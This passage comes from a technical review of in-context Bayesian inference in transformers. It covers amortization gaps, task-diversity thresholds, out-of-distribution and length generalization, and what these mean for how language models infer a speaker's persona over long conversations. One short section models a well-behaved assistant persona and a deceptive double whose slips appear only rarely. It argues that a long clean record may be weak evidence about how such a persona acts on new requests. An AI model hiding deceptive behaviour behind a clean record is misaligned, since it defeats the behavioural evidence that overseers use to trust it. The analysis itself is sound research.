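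Shreshtth and colleagues describe a transformer's attention layer as a weighted average whose weights depend on the content and add up to one. Young leaves open whether attention can recover the statistics that plain averaging loses. However, even a weighted average can lose the number of observations, which Bayesian inference needs. With personas A and B, the average evidence per turn is the same after 10 turns as after 100, although an exact reasoner would be far more certain after 100. A sum would preserve the difference. A transformer can get the count in other ways, such as from its encoding of positions, but it has to learn to use that count correctly, including at lengths that are rare in training.

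A further experiment by Shreshtth and colleagues is the closest match to a conversation longer than any in training. They trained a transformer to estimate 100 coefficients from 400 to 500 observations, then gave it up to 1,000. With a fifth of the coefficients equal to zero, the spread of its estimates across repeated datasets fell from 0.140 at 500 observations to 0.062 at 1,000. Ordinary least squares would have a spread of about 0.050 at 500 and 0.033 at 1,000. We can't tell from the smaller spread whether the network's amortization gap grew or shrank, because a network that is wrong in the same way every time also has a small spread.

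### Repairs

An ordinary prior-data fitted network stores a single prior in its weights. Zhu and colleagues instead supply the prior in the context. Their transformer reads 20 example datasets, separated by markers, whose parameters come from a common prior. It then reads the target dataset, for which it has to make predictions. On linear regression, it had a negligible gap for priors within the training range, and it did better than the hierarchical sampler for priors outside that range when data were scarce. A network without the examples did worse throughout. In a classification task, the network without examples needed about 20 observations to catch up, whereas the one with examples was accurate after five. Zhu and colleagues also checked that the transformer wasn't treating the examples as extra observations from the target dataset. Its predictions were much closer to the correct posterior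 than to one that pooled all the data.

The repair can make predictions worse when the test data differ from the training data. Zhu and colleagues applied it to air temperatures, using the negative log-likelihood as the loss, which can fall below zero. When the training data covered all of 2019, two example datasets lowered the test loss from −2.02 to −2.33, with a similar gain on data from 2020. They then trained on the first half of 2019, held back its last two weeks for validation, and tested on the second half. The example datasets raised the test loss from −0.39 to 7.13, even though they improved the validation loss from −1.28 to −2.06. The network had apparently learned to rely on correlations that didn't hold when the season changed.

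A chatbot developer could try something similar by opening a conversation with sample dialogues from the intended persona, as in the early fourteen-conversation prompt. But Zhu and colleagues trained their network specifically to use such examples. The temperature result is another reason to test the method on long conversations before relying on it there.

Rochussen and Fortuin (2026), in *Amortising Inference and Meta-Learning Priors in Neural Networks*, build part of Bayes' rule into the network. A learned component converts each observation into a simplified one with its own noise level. A fixed formula then combines these with the prior, layer by layer:

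$$\text{posterior precision}=\text{prior precision}+\sum_{n}\text{precision added by observation } n,$$

where precision is the inverse of variance. Their training objective also rewards accurate posteriors as well as good predictions. Because the contributions simply add up, the model can read a large dataset in batches and end up with the same posterior as if it had read everything at once.

In principle this should help with inputs longer than those in training, since the network doesn't have to learn how to add. It still has to learn how much evidence each observation provides, and small errors accumulate. If a network overestimated the evidence for persona A by 0.05 nats per turn, its log-odds would be off by 5 nats after 100 turns. A variant in which attention lets observations influence one another's conversion also loses the batch property. A chat model needs that influence, because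 the meaning of a reply depends on what came before.

Bayes' rule also offers a check that needs no reference posterior. For a given dataset,

$$\frac{p(\theta)\,p(D\mid\theta)}{p(\theta\mid D)}=p(D)$$

whatever the value of $\theta$. One can put the network's posterior in the denominator and penalise it when the ratio varies with $\theta$. This *self-consistency* loss works on real data as well as simulated data, but it requires a formula for $p(D\mid\theta)$. Nobody has such a formula for the personas in a language model.

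### From simulated datasets to conversations

Neural posterior estimation has an explicit training target because the simulator records the parameter that generated each dataset. Language models train on web pages without labels for the persona behind each page, and their loss doesn't include one. A prior-data fitted network doesn't need such labels either, but its designers can simulate as many training problems as they like, of the same kind and length as the test problems. Language model developers are limited to the long conversations they can find or generate.

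Most of these experiments also use simpler data, with observations that are independent once the parameter is fixed and whose order carries no information. Several of the networks are designed for data with these two properties, which conversations lack.

These differences make it hard to apply the good results to language models in long conversations. A transformer that can match a sampler on regression with eight inputs may not be able to track a speaker through 500 messages. The bad results are also hard to apply, because the network that did poorly with 50 candidates was much smaller than a typical language model and had far less training.

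## Small transformers tested on tasks outside their training set

A long conversation may come from a kind of speaker that appears in no training document. To see how transformers handle this, researchers train small ones on a limited set of tasks for which they can write down the exact Bayesian answer, then test them on tasks outside that set.

### A finite list of regression tasks

Studies of this kind follow the design of *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* (Raventós, Paul and colleagues, 2023). Each task is a list $w$ of eight numbers. A prompt contains up to 16 examples, each pairing a random list $x$ of eight numbers with $y=w\cdot x$ plus noise, and the network has to predict the next $y$. During training, every $w$ comes from a fixed list of $M$ tasks, drawn once from a normal distribution. The test tasks come from the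 same distribution but aren't on the list.

A reasoner who knows the list gives each task a posterior weight and averages:

$$\hat w=\sum_{i=1}^{M}P\big(w^{(i)}\mid\text{examples}\big)\,w^{(i)},\qquad P\big(w^{(i)}\mid\text{examples}\big)\propto\exp\Big(-\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\sum_j\big(y_j-w^{(i)}\cdot x_j\big)^2\Big),$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the noise. No other predictor has a lower expected training loss. Its rival is *ridge regression*, the exact answer for a reasoner who expects any $w$ from the bell-shaped distribution:

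$$\hat w=(X^\top X+\sigma^2 I)^{-1}X^\top y,$$

where $X$ and $y$ collect the examples. This formula makes no use of the list.

The list predictor and ridge regression can disagree sharply about a new task. Suppose $w$ is a single number, the list contains only 1 and −1, and the true value is 0.5. At the noise level that Raventós and colleagues used, each example adds 4 nats on average in favour of 1 over −1. After ten examples, ridge regression typically estimates about 0.49, while the list predictor assigns practically all its probability to 1, and further examples won't correct it.

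With up to about 64 training tasks, the network behaved like the list predictor and did badly on new tasks. With more tasks, it moved toward ridge regression. Below a *task-diversity threshold* between $2^{14}$ and $2^{15}$ tasks (16,384 and 32,768), training on more sequences per task brought the network closer to the list predictor. Above the threshold, it brought the network closer to ridge regression, although the list predictor would still have had a lower training loss. A standard run has 128 million sequences, or about 3,900 for each of $2^{15}$ tasks, so the network had plenty of exposure to each task.

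Raventós and colleagues tested whether the network was using the list but had stored it imprecisely. They replaced each listed task with a small bell curve around it and chose the width that worked best on new tasks. At moderate diversity, the network still did better on new tasks than this blurred list. The threshold was between $2^{11}$ and $2^{12}$ for a smaller network, and it roughly doubled each time the number of dimensions doubled. Stronger weight decay, a penalty on large weights, lowered the threshold but also made the predictions worse.

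Whether a network above the threshold has an inference gap depends on what counts as the training distribution. If it is the list of $M$ tasks, the network has a gap even on ordinary training prompts, and that gap is what lets it solve new tasks. If it is the bell curve that the tasks were drawn from, the gap almost disappears. The same choice arises for a language model, whose exact answer can be defined over either the speakers in the corpus or the wider process that produces speakers. The definition of $G(c)$ uses the process behind the collected documents, which is closer to the second.

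### When each strategy wins

Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, found the same two strategies in linear regression, a classification task, and a game of guessing the next ball from an urn with unknown proportions. The *memorizing* predictor uses the training tasks themselves, while the *generalizing* predictor uses only the distribution they came from. Increasing the number of training tasks moved their networks from memorizing to generalizing. But with an intermediate number of tasks, the networks generalized early in training and memorized later.

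Wurgaft and colleagues model training as a Bayesian choice between memorizing and generalizing. The memorizing predictor fits the training data better, but it is more complex because it has to store every task. A preference for simple solutions favours the generalizing predictor early on, and the memorizing predictor's better fit counts for more as training data accumulate. In their model, the network's output at any point in training is an average of the two predictors, weighted by how strongly this trade-off favours each. They report that, with three fitted parameters, the model matches the networks' predictions almost perfectly throughout training. They also find that the time before a network starts to memorize grows more than proportionally with the number of tasks.

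The threshold may therefore be only the point at which nobody trains for long enough to see memorization. Raventós and colleagues doubt that undertraining explains it. In their smaller network, they measured how long the predictions kept approaching ridge regression before turning away. Below the threshold, this time grew roughly as the square root of the number of tasks. Near the threshold the pattern broke, and above it the predictions kept approaching ridge regression for all 2 million training steps. However, a finite run can't rule out a later reversal, and a real threshold and undertraining would both produce the same results at lower task diversity.

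### New values and new kinds of function

In these experiments, the new tasks come from the same distribution as the training tasks. Results seem to conflict when researchers test on tasks further from that distribution.

In *Can In-Context Learning Really Generalize to Out-of-Distribution Tasks?*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained three networks, one on linear functions, one on quadratic functions and one on functions computed by a small neural network, then gave each network examples of the other two kinds. With enough examples, each did about as well as the best fit from its own training class. The network trained on linear functions treated a quadratic function as though it were linear, and its error jumped when the number of examples equalled the number of input dimensions, as it does in linear regression.

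The best fit from the wrong function class can be useless. For example, if $y=x^2$ and $x$ is symmetric around zero, the best line through the origin is flat, so more examples don't help. When Wang and colleagues trained a network on several function classes at once, it tended to use the class that best fitted the prompt.

By contrast, Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, report that networks trained on part of a task space can do well on all of it. Their tasks are linear functions whose ten weights form a point on a sphere. They drew the training tasks from a cap around one pole and varied the angle from the pole to the edge of the cap. Networks trained on caps up to about 120° did well only inside the cap. Those trained on larger caps did about equally well everywhere on the sphere, including near the opposite pole.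 When the examples were noisy, the change came at about 135°.

The untrained region is smaller than these angles suggest. In ten dimensions most of a sphere's surface lies near its equator, so a 120° cap covers about 94% of it and a 135° cap more than 99%. Some of the remaining tasks are still far from the training set, since the opposite pole is 60° from the nearest task in a 120° cap. More impressively, networks trained on a 45° cap, less than 1% of the surface, already had some success outside it. An exact reasoner whose prior covers only the cap can at best settle on the nearest task inside it, and the networks did better than that.

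The number of tasks also mattered. Goddard and colleagues trained 480 networks, varying the number of training tasks from 4 to 2,048 and the size of the cap. With few tasks, the networks handled only the tasks they had trained on. With many tasks from a narrow cap, they could also handle new tasks within that cap. They succeeded across the whole sphere only when trained on many tasks from a wide cap. When the prompt was short, however, networks trained on a narrow cap beat ordinary least squares on tasks from that cap.

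Goddard and colleagues changed the weights but kept the functions linear, so a regression procedure learned on one part of the sphere also works on the rest. Wang and colleagues changed the form of the function, which calls for a procedure that training never rewarded. Both results are consistent with the models fitting the best linear function, which works only if the new task is linear.

Another experiment by Wang and colleagues supports this reading. They trained networks to compute a linear score and report it using arbitrary labels defined by the examples in the prompt. A network trained with enough different labels could use new ones, but it failed when the score came from a quadratic function, even though the right label was in the prompt. They also tested Llama-3-8B, a pretrained language model, on a random linear mapping from words to ten labels. Its accuracy was close to the 10%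 expected from guessing, but much higher when it could copy the answer from an earlier example. A small transformer trained on the same task solved it, so the task can be learned.

### Two modes in one network

Yan, Yang and Zhong (2026), in *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers*, show that a single network can use both strategies. They trained transformers with 6 or 16 layers on three kinds of sequence:

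- rolls of a six-sided die with unknown bias
- regression examples with six unknown weights
- Markov chains over six symbols, where each symbol's probability depends on the one before

In *Bayesian task retrieval*, the network averages the predictions of the tasks it saw in training, weighted by their posterior probabilities. In *extrapolative task learning*, it uses statistics of the current sequence. These are the counts of each face for the die, the ridge solution for regression, and the counts of which symbol follows which for the Markov chain.

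Suppose that training contained two equally common dice: a fair one, and a loaded one that shows a six 80% of the time and each other face 4% of the time. A new die shows 30 sixes in 60 rolls, with the other rolls spread over the other faces. Retrieval assigns a probability of 98.6% to the loaded die and predicts another six with probability 79%. Counting with a uniform prior over all possible dice gives

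$$\frac{30+1}{60+6}=47\%.$$

As in Huszár's example, a reasoner who knows only two sources can become nearly certain of one that fits badly.

#### The posterior inside the network

A transformer layer represents each token by a long list of numbers, its *hidden state*. Yan, Yang and Zhong averaged the hidden states over many sequences from one task and subtracted the average over all tasks to get what they call a *task vector*. Three task vectors form a triangle, and in the middle layers the hidden state behaved like a point inside it. As the sequence got longer, the point moved toward the corner for the task the sequence came from.

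Its location also closely matched the exact posterior. For the Markov chains, the corner with the largest weight corresponded to the most probable task at essentially every position checked, and the weights explained 98% of the variation in the posterior. When random vectors replaced the task vectors, the largest weight matched the most probable task at 72% of positions, and the weights explained 16% of the variation.

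The researchers moved the hidden state to random points in the triangle to test whether its position affects predictions. The network's predictions shifted toward the matching mixture of tasks, and their divergence from that mixture fell from 0.11 to 0.03 for the die and from 0.23 to 0.06 for the Markov chain. The network did well even in the middle of the triangle, where a rule that picks only the most probable task would have done badly. This is good evidence that the network averages over tasks, at least when there are only three.

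#### Three common tasks and many rare ones

In the next experiment, three *major* tasks had a combined prior of 0.9, and up to 1,024 *minor* tasks shared the other 0.1. The networks stayed close to Bayesian retrieval when there were few minor tasks and moved toward extrapolative learning when there were many. The more minor tasks there were, the earlier in training this shift happened.

Because the minor tasks had a fixed total share, adding more of them left less data for each. In a dice run of about 3.8 million sequences, that share gives 24,000 sequences to each of 16 minor tasks but only 375 to each of 1,024. When Yan, Yang and Zhong held the data per minor task constant, the transition disappeared over the range they could test. Making the network wider or training it for longer only moved the transition to larger numbers of tasks. They conclude that the amount of data per task, not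 network capacity, causes the transition.

Raventós and colleagues found that extra data per task can *strengthen* generalization, but only above $2^{14}$ tasks. Below that number, extra data favoured the list predictor, as in this experiment. Wurgaft and colleagues' results are harder to reconcile with these, because their networks moved from generalizing to memorizing during training, whereas these moved from retrieval to extrapolation. This is probably because a network here can remove most of its loss by first learning the three tasks that make up 90% of the data.

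#### Separate subspaces

The triangle lies in a plane, which has too few dimensions to represent every new task. A six-sided die, for example, has five free probabilities, and two numbers can't record all five accurately. For networks whose predictions change smoothly with the hidden state, Yan, Yang and Zhong prove that if new tasks vary in many more than two ways, some of their hidden states must lie outside the plane.

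In the experiments, the separation was stronger than the theorem requires. With many minor tasks, the hidden states for new tasks were nearly orthogonal to the plane, so almost none of their variation lay in it. That alone is weak evidence, because a plane spans only 2 of the space's 128 dimensions. However, the relevant hidden states started inside the plane and left it during training, and the network needed the directions they moved into to predict new tasks.

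The researchers showed this by removing the hidden state's component in the plane and, in a separate test, suppressing a small set of directions outside the plane that they had found by optimization on minor tasks. The table gives the resulting rise in loss as a percentage of the loss that context normally removes, so a rise of 100% means the context no longer reduces loss.

| Sequences | Plane disabled: major tasks | Plane disabled: new tasks | Other directions disabled: major tasks | Other directions disabled: new tasks |
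|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dice | 211% | 12% | 4% | 96% |
| Markov chains | 132% | 13% | 2% | 99.6% |
| Regression | 84% | −1% | 3% | 85% |

Disabling the plane damaged predictions for the three major tasks and largely spared the new ones. Disabling the other directions did the reverse. Disabling the same number of random directions raised the loss on new tasks by only about 2% to 3%. The researchers subtracted more than the whole component for the directions outside the plane, which partly reversed the signal rather than just removing it. The separation held only in the middle layers and disappeared in the last ones.

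These sequences all have short-range structure, so a few statistics can summarize them. On a bracket language that requires long-range matching, the hidden states no longer had such a summary. Even so, Yan, Yang and Zhong found signs of a similar geometry in pretrained language models, both for personas and for simple word tasks such as giving an antonym or a French translation. In 11 of 12 models, prompts with unnatural versions of the word tasks produced hidden states nearly orthogonal to those for the ordinary versions. They didn't intervene on these states, so it is unclear whether pretrained models rely on the separation.

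### Failures on rare tasks, inputs and lengths

Extrapolation can fail even when the form of the function stays the same. In *Towards Better Understanding of In-Context Learning Ability from In-Context Uncertainty Quantification*, Liu, Cai and colleagues (2024) trained transformers to predict both $y$ and the uncertainty of that prediction. The noise in training usually had a standard deviation near 1, and the prior that generated the training tasks gave a standard deviation of 2 or more a probability of roughly 1 in 3 million. They tested the networks with noise of around 0.5, 2 and 4.

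The exact Bayesian predictor started from the same mistaken expectation and corrected it as examples came in. The transformers deviated from this predictor, most of all when the shift was large. Training on 65,536 tasks instead of 4,096 reduced the error. This is unusually direct evidence of an inference gap on rare inputs, because the test noise was extremely improbable but not impossible under the prior, and exact inference adjusted to it where networks with nearly optimal loss on ordinary prompts failed to.

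Earlier studies found that such networks also fail when the inputs $x$ come from a different distribution. When Liu and colleagues gave every training sequence its own random scale for each input dimension, the trained network performed better on four other input distributions, including one with a scale not used in training.

They traced a failure on longer prompts to a different cause, the standard encoding of token positions. A network that used this encoding and was trained on prompts of at most 44 examples became much less accurate beyond that number. Without position encodings, it stayed close to the exact answer up to 100 examples. The network with encodings also improved when training sequences started at random positions, which exposed it to later position codes without longer prompts. This fits An and colleagues' finding that undertrained position encodings limit a language model's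 use of distant text. Dropping the encodings loses no needed information in regression, where the order of the examples is irrelevant, but the meaning of a dialogue depends on its order.

#### Attention to too few examples

*Why Transformers Struggle with Distribution-Independent In-Context Learning* (Naim, Bolte and Asher, 2026) tests transformers on polynomial regression without noise, where a few examples determine the whole function and ordinary least squares recovers it exactly. The coefficients ranged from −1 to 1 in training, and the researchers then widened this range without changing the inputs. For straight lines, the last column compares the transformer's error with the error from always predicting zero.

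| Coefficient range | Mean squared error | Share of the error from predicting zero |
|---|---|---|
| −1 to 1 | 0.000009 | 0.002% |
| −2 to 2 | 0.04 | 2% |
| −3 to 3 | 0.62 | 16% |
| −5 to 5 | 4.29 | 39% |
| −10 to 10 | 27.06 | 61% |

So a network that can fit any line with coefficients between −1 and 1 hasn't learned least squares in general. Goddard and colleagues' networks extrapolated to new directions on the sphere and to smaller weights, but the weights here were larger than any in training.

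A final normalization step, which limits how large the output can be, is part of the cause. But a network trained without that step failed in much the same way, with an error of 35.98 in the widest range. Naim and colleagues therefore looked at attention, the transformer's weighted average over earlier tokens. Each token gets a score, and its weight is proportional to the exponential of that score. If the difference between two scores grows from 2 to 4, the ratio of their weights grows from about 7 to about 55.

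To count how many tokens contribute, they used the *effective context size*,

$$\frac{1}{\sum_j a_j^2},$$

where $a_j$ is the weight on token $j$. It equals the number of tokens if the weights are all the same, and 1 if a single token has all the weight. When they moved only the final input far outside the training range, the average effective context in the first layer shrank to about 1.8 tokens. The examples were still in the prompt, but that layer's attention drew on fewer than two tokens' worth of them.

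It is less clear whether this concentration causes the failure. Flattening the attention weights in a trained network didn't restore its accuracy, and training new networks with flatter attention or several alternative attention rules didn't help either. The shrinking context may be a symptom of a wider problem.

Attention can also fail by spreading out. In *Theory on Attention Dynamics for Out-of-Distribution In-Context Learning*, Deng, Lin and colleagues (2026) analyse a one-layer transformer that learns to find the earlier example whose input matches the current one. If the test inputs are orthogonal to all the training inputs, every example gets the same score, so the network averages over all the answers and does no better than guessing. The correct match also gets no higher score than the others when the input is an equal mixture of all the training inputs, even though its parts are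 familiar. This network is much simpler than the others in this section, but the result shows that unfamiliar input does not always narrow attention.

### An inference about unfamiliar conversations

None of these networks tracked a speaker through a dialogue, so applying their results to conversations is an inference. A language model's standard Assistant resembles a major task because post-training supplies many examples of it, while an unusual speaker with little training text resembles a minor task. The model might therefore weigh known personas in an ordinary conversation but continue an unfamiliar one from that conversation's statistics, such as how often the speaker has apologized or how long the replies have been.

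Counting could work better than retrieval for a speaker who falls between known personas, such as the earlier assistant that offers help in half of its replies. After 100 replies, a network choosing between personas A and B would typically put the chance of an offer close to 61% or 39%, while a network that counted offers would put it at about 50%.

Counting would also discard what makes a persona useful for prediction. If patient speakers rarely invent sources, a model that retrieves a persona can use patience as evidence about honesty before the conversation contains any citations, while a model that only tallies closing lines can't. With counting, even a long record of good replies to easy requests would be weak evidence of how the assistant will handle a new kind of request, which is the case the persona-convergence argument is meant to cover.

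Counting may also overestimate the chance of behaviour that hasn't appeared yet. In the earlier example of a well-behaved character and its deceptive double, an exact reasoner puts the chance of a slip after 50 clean replies at 0.04%. A counter that starts with a uniform prior over slip rates puts it at $1/52$, or 1.9%, which is about 45 times as high. A prior that favoured low slip rates would reduce this estimate, so the size of the error depends on what the network learned about speakers in general.

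Language models may not switch modes so neatly. Raventós and colleagues point out that nobody knows how to divide a text corpus into tasks or measure their diversity, so we can't place a language model above or below the threshold. Llama-3-8B, though trained on very diverse text, scored near chance on the random word mapping, so diverse training doesn't guarantee that a model will learn a new rule from its context. A network can also count only the features it learned to track in training, which may not include the ones that matter in a strange conversation.

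Two traits that usually occur together, such as patience and careful sourcing, could help distinguish a model that uses knowledge of personas from one that counts. The test conversation would clearly establish the first trait and give no direct evidence about the second. If the model's predictions about the second trait shifted as the first became clearer, it would be using knowledge of personas; otherwise, counting would better describe what it does.

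## Whether long dialogues recombine familiar parts or exceed the training range

A long conversation can be new to a network even if the kind of speaker is familiar. Each exchange may resemble thousands in the training text, even though no training text contained so many in a row. Whether this causes an inference gap depends on what is new about the conversation.

In *compositional interpolation*, the input is a new combination of trained parts, joined in a way that also occurred in training. For example, a model that has read tax law and limericks on many other subjects might be given a limerick about tax law. In *extrapolation*, some quantity or relation lies outside the trained range, as when a network trained to add numbers of up to ten digits must add forty-digit numbers. *Compositional generalization* is the ability to solve unseen problems by combining familiar ones. *Length generalization*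 is the ability to maintain performance on inputs longer than those in training.

A user might ask an assistant about a leaking tap, then a tax form, then a birthday poem, in a conversation of 300 turns, counting each message and its reply as one turn. This is interpolation in topic and style, but if the training conversations stop at 20 turns, it is extrapolation in turn count, distance between tokens and accumulated self-reference. The conversation has 15 times as many turns as the longest one in training. At the average length of a WildChat round, it has about 221,000 tokens, nearly all of them between the first reply and the last. The last reply also follows 299 replies that the model wrote itself, some of which refer back to earlier ones.

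The same conversation can both recombine familiar parts and exceed the training range, and which description matters depends on what the network computes. If training conversations had at most 20 turns, a network that uses the turn number in its calculation gets an untrained value at turn 21, but one that only keeps a running estimate of the speaker may encounter nothing new.

### The case for recombination

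The argument that long dialogues are mostly interpolation has four premises:

1. Long documents, two-person dialogue, helpful answers and consistent characters are each common in training text.
2. Predicting a persona's next reply requires only a compact running summary of the conversation.
3. Training on short conversations teaches the network to update this summary in a way that works at any length.
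4. The network can combine skills that it learned from different kinds of text.

The counts of training text broadly support the first premise, although books have become scarce in open corpora. Lampinen and colleagues add a reason to think that ordinary text trains the relevant skills. They treat working out what "it" refers to in a sentence as a simple form of in-context learning, and suggest that more complex forms develop from such cases. Their proposal explains where the skills might come from, but not how far they extend.

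### How compact the summary can be

For personas A and B, the summary is the number of replies that end with an offer of help minus the number that don't. With the 90/10 prior and 0.45 nats per reply, a surplus of 20 gives log-odds of 11.2. Increasing the surplus further changes the predicted chance of another offer by less than a thousandth of a percentage point.

So for every 300-turn conversation, there is a conversation of at most 20 turns after which an exact reasoner makes the same prediction to within 0.03 percentage points. Real speakers differ in many habits, so a summary of a real conversation would need more numbers, as well as any facts that later replies depend on.

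Yan and colleagues found some evidence that a language model keeps a summary of this kind. They gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct up to 128 statements by one persona, followed by the words "Another statement about myself:". From the model's hidden state at that point, they estimated the weight on each of three personas. The weight on the correct one rose from one third with no statements to 0.95 with 128. A second model gave similar results. The study had no exact posterior to compare these weights with, and the statements were a plain list with no user replies.

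#### The planted bracket language

The same researchers also built a case in which a network doesn't compress its context this way. The hidden variable is one of the 16,796 balanced strings of 20 brackets, in which every closing bracket matches an earlier opening one. Each position in a sequence has a 25% chance of holding the next bracket from the string, and otherwise holds a random digit from 0 to 5. Neighbouring brackets are therefore about four tokens apart on average.

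A small transformer reached nearly the lowest possible loss on these sequences. The running count of open brackets left 58% to 84% of the variation in its hidden state unexplained, while the full sequence of brackets so far left only about 3%, so the network had stored the whole history. After seven brackets there are 35 possible histories but only four possible counts, and after ten there are 252 histories and six counts.

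Yan and colleagues say this language has no compact summary, because no fixed number of recent tokens captures the bracket history. In Markov chains where the next symbol depended on up to ten earlier ones, the compact representation remained. But the bracket language does have a short summary for prediction. If all 16,796 strings are equally likely, the number of brackets so far and the running count determine the exact probability of the next bracket. A network can evidently store a full history even when two numbers would be enough.

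This is a problem for the third premise. Storing histories works for 20 brackets, but after 40 brackets there are about 138 billion possible histories. A network that predicts well on short conversations may likewise rely on something other than a running total, and this wouldn't show up in its loss on those conversations.

### The simulation criterion

Izzo, Nichani and Lee (2025), in *Quantitative Bounds for Length Generalization in Transformers*, prove that for some simple transformers, a method learned on short inputs carries over to long ones when the network's computation on a long input can be simulated on a shorter input from the trained range.

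Let $f$ be the function to be learned and $g$ the trained network, both of them transformers of the same restricted type. Given a long input $x$, the proof constructs a short input $z$ such that

$$f(x)\approx f(z)\approx g(z)\approx g(x).$$

The middle step holds because training has made the two transformers agree on short inputs. The outer steps require a single $z$ that imitates $x$ for both. On sufficiently long inputs, their attention becomes a plain average over the tokens that tie for the highest score. The output then depends mainly on the proportions of different tokens among these tied tokens, so $z$ only has to preserve those proportions. For example, a sequence with six zeros and four ones can imitate one with 180 zeros and 120 ones.

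The theorem for one-layer transformers says that if $f$ and $g$ differ by at most $\varepsilon$ on every input of length up to $N$, they differ by at most a constant multiple of $\varepsilon$ on inputs of any length. Up to a constant factor, the required $N$ is no more than the larger of two lengths:

$$N_1=2^{p/\gamma}\qquad\text{and}\qquad N_2=\tau^2\,|\Sigma|^6\,\Delta^7\left(\frac{L}{\varepsilon}\right)^{2}.$$

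Here $|\Sigma|$ is the vocabulary size, $L$ grows with the size of the weights, $p$ is the number of bits of numerical precision, and $\gamma$ is the smallest gap between two different attention scores. The transformers can accept inputs of unlimited length, but their position codes repeat with period $\Delta$, and exact relative distance affects attention only up to $\tau$ tokens back.

These values are far from those of a language model. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the factor $|\Sigma|^6$ alone is $10^{30}$. With 16 bits of precision, $2^{p/\gamma}$ is 65,536 if the smallest gap is 1, and more than 4 billion if it is 0.5. Since $N$ is a sufficient length, a network trained on much shorter inputs could still succeed. Izzo and colleagues leave open whether the gap matters in practice or only in their proof. They also prove a version for two layers, compared with the dozens in a language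 model, and its bound can grow exponentially with the size of the first layer's weights.

The theorem also assumes agreement on *every* short input, whereas training lowers the average error. Izzo and colleagues prove a weaker result for average error, assuming each token is drawn independently from a random distribution over the vocabulary. An average error of $\varepsilon$ on short inputs guarantees only an error of order $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$ on long ones, so an error of 0.01 could grow to about 0.1.

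Any such result has to assume some similarity between short and long inputs. Izzo and colleagues give the example of short sequences that use one half of the vocabulary and long sequences that use the other half. A network could do well on the short sequences and still have learned nothing about the long ones. Long dialogues aren't that different from short ones, but a larger share of them is role-play, and their users have more earlier text to refer back to.

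#### Proportions and totals

Persona inference also fits the theorem badly for a more basic reason. The simulation preserves the *proportion* of replies with an offer of help, but the exact log-odds depend on the *surplus*, which usually grows with the length of the conversation.

Suppose every training conversation had 20 turns. The prior favours A, so at that length an exact reasoner favours A whenever more than about 38% of replies end with an offer. At 300 turns the evidence outweighs the prior, and the correct cutoff is about 49%. A network that learned the 38% cutoff and applied it to 300-turn conversations would mistake B for A about 65% of the time, while an exact reasoner would do so in fewer than one conversation in 5,000.

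No fixed cutoff on the proportion is right at every length. A real network doesn't have to use a fixed cutoff, since it can get the length from its encoding of positions. Training conversations of different lengths would also give it examples of how the right cutoff changes between, say, 2 and 20 turns. But it would have to extrapolate that change to turn 300, even if every reply in the conversation looked familiar.

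### Experiments and theory on longer inputs

A network that relies too little on the evidence in its input can still benefit from longer inputs. *Pretrain-Test Task Alignment Governs Generalization in In-Context Learning* (Letey, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues, 2025) analyses a simplified attention layer that learns linear regression from examples. For each input dimension, the layer averages over the examples to get a noisy estimate of the true weight, then shrinks that estimate by an amount fixed in training.

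The effect of a longer prompt is easy to calculate in the simplest case of their model, with unlimited training data and independent weights of variance 1. If $\alpha$ is the number of examples per dimension and $\rho$ the variance of the noise in the answers, the estimate has an error variance of about $(1+\rho)/\alpha$. Training with $\alpha_{\text{train}}$ examples per dimension leads the layer to multiply it by

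$$s=\frac{1}{1+(1+\rho)/\alpha_{\text{train}}},$$

so its error in a test with $\alpha_{\text{test}}$ examples per dimension is

$$(1-s)^2+s^2\,\frac{1+\rho}{\alpha_{\text{test}}}.$$

With $\rho=0.01$ and two examples per dimension in training, $s$ is 0.66. The error is 0.34 at the training length and 0.13 with ten times as many examples. It can never fall below 0.11, because the layer still shrinks its estimate by the amount suited to the shorter training prompts. The same layer trained at the longer length would have an error of 0.05. A longer context therefore reduces the error but increases its ratio to the error that training at that length would achieve. The 38% cutoff involves the same mistake.

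Izzo and colleagues found a similar levelling-off when they trained one-layer and two-layer transformers on artificial tasks and tested them on longer sequences. The loss stopped rising beyond a certain length. It settled lower with longer training sequences and higher with more complex tasks. If persona inference behaved this way, a network trained on short conversations would make a lasting error in long ones, but the error wouldn't keep growing with length.

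#### Which tasks carry over

In *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test*, Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson (2026) trained small transformers on many tasks with inputs of size 8 to 32, tested them on sizes up to 256, and compared the results across tasks. They did five training runs for each of 27 configurations, which combined three model sizes with nine ways of encoding positions. A run succeeded if its accuracy, corrected for guessing, stayed above 90% at every size.

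One of the successes was *majority*, which requires deciding which of two symbols is more common. This is the A/B problem with equal priors. The correct cutoff is 50% at every length, so a network can get the right answer from proportions alone. That doesn't work in the persona example, where the priors are unequal.

Results were worse on bracket strings. When nesting was at most four deep, the networks solved the task at every size they trained on, but none solved it across the whole range of longer inputs. With one type of bracket and unlimited nesting, a running count is enough to solve the task, and one run in one of the 27 configurations generalized to size 256. So training can produce a length-independent solution, but it rarely did here.

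The best position encoding also depended on the task. At greater lengths, looking up an item by its position worked with one traditional encoding, finding an earlier occurrence of a symbol worked with relative-distance encodings, and handling unlimited bracket nesting worked only without position encoding. Tracking a speaker through a dialogue probably requires both looking things up and adding up evidence, so an encoding that suits one may hinder the other.

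Altabaa and colleagues also gave the tasks to five pretrained language models, with reasoning switched off. The models had some success with the majority task on short inputs but failed as the inputs grew towards 128 items. With reasoning, GPT-5 solved most of the tasks at that length. The failure shows that a skill small transformers carried over to longer inputs need not be reliable in a much larger model. It doesn't show that the models can't weigh evidence about a speaker, because they were prompted to compare the counts explicitly, whereas persona inference happens as a side effect of predicting text.

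#### More training can shorten the reach

The length at which a network starts to fail also depends on how it was trained. In *Length Generalization Needs Proper Regularization*, Vasylenko, Lindemann and colleagues (2026) trained 400-million-parameter transformers on 2,000-token windows and tested them on longer inputs throughout training. With the usual weight decay, performance on longer inputs peaked after roughly 12,000 to 28,000 steps and then got worse. Without weight decay, the peak came at 44,000 steps and was 55% higher on a long-context benchmark, but by the end of training the score had fallen to almost half its peak.

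The researchers interpret this as overfitting to the training length. *Dropout*, which randomly blanks out some of the network's internal signals during training, greatly reduced the problem. They also modified SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model, so that some of its layers could look back only 4,000 tokens. After further training with dropout on windows of that length, the model made no errors finding facts hidden in texts 64 times as long.

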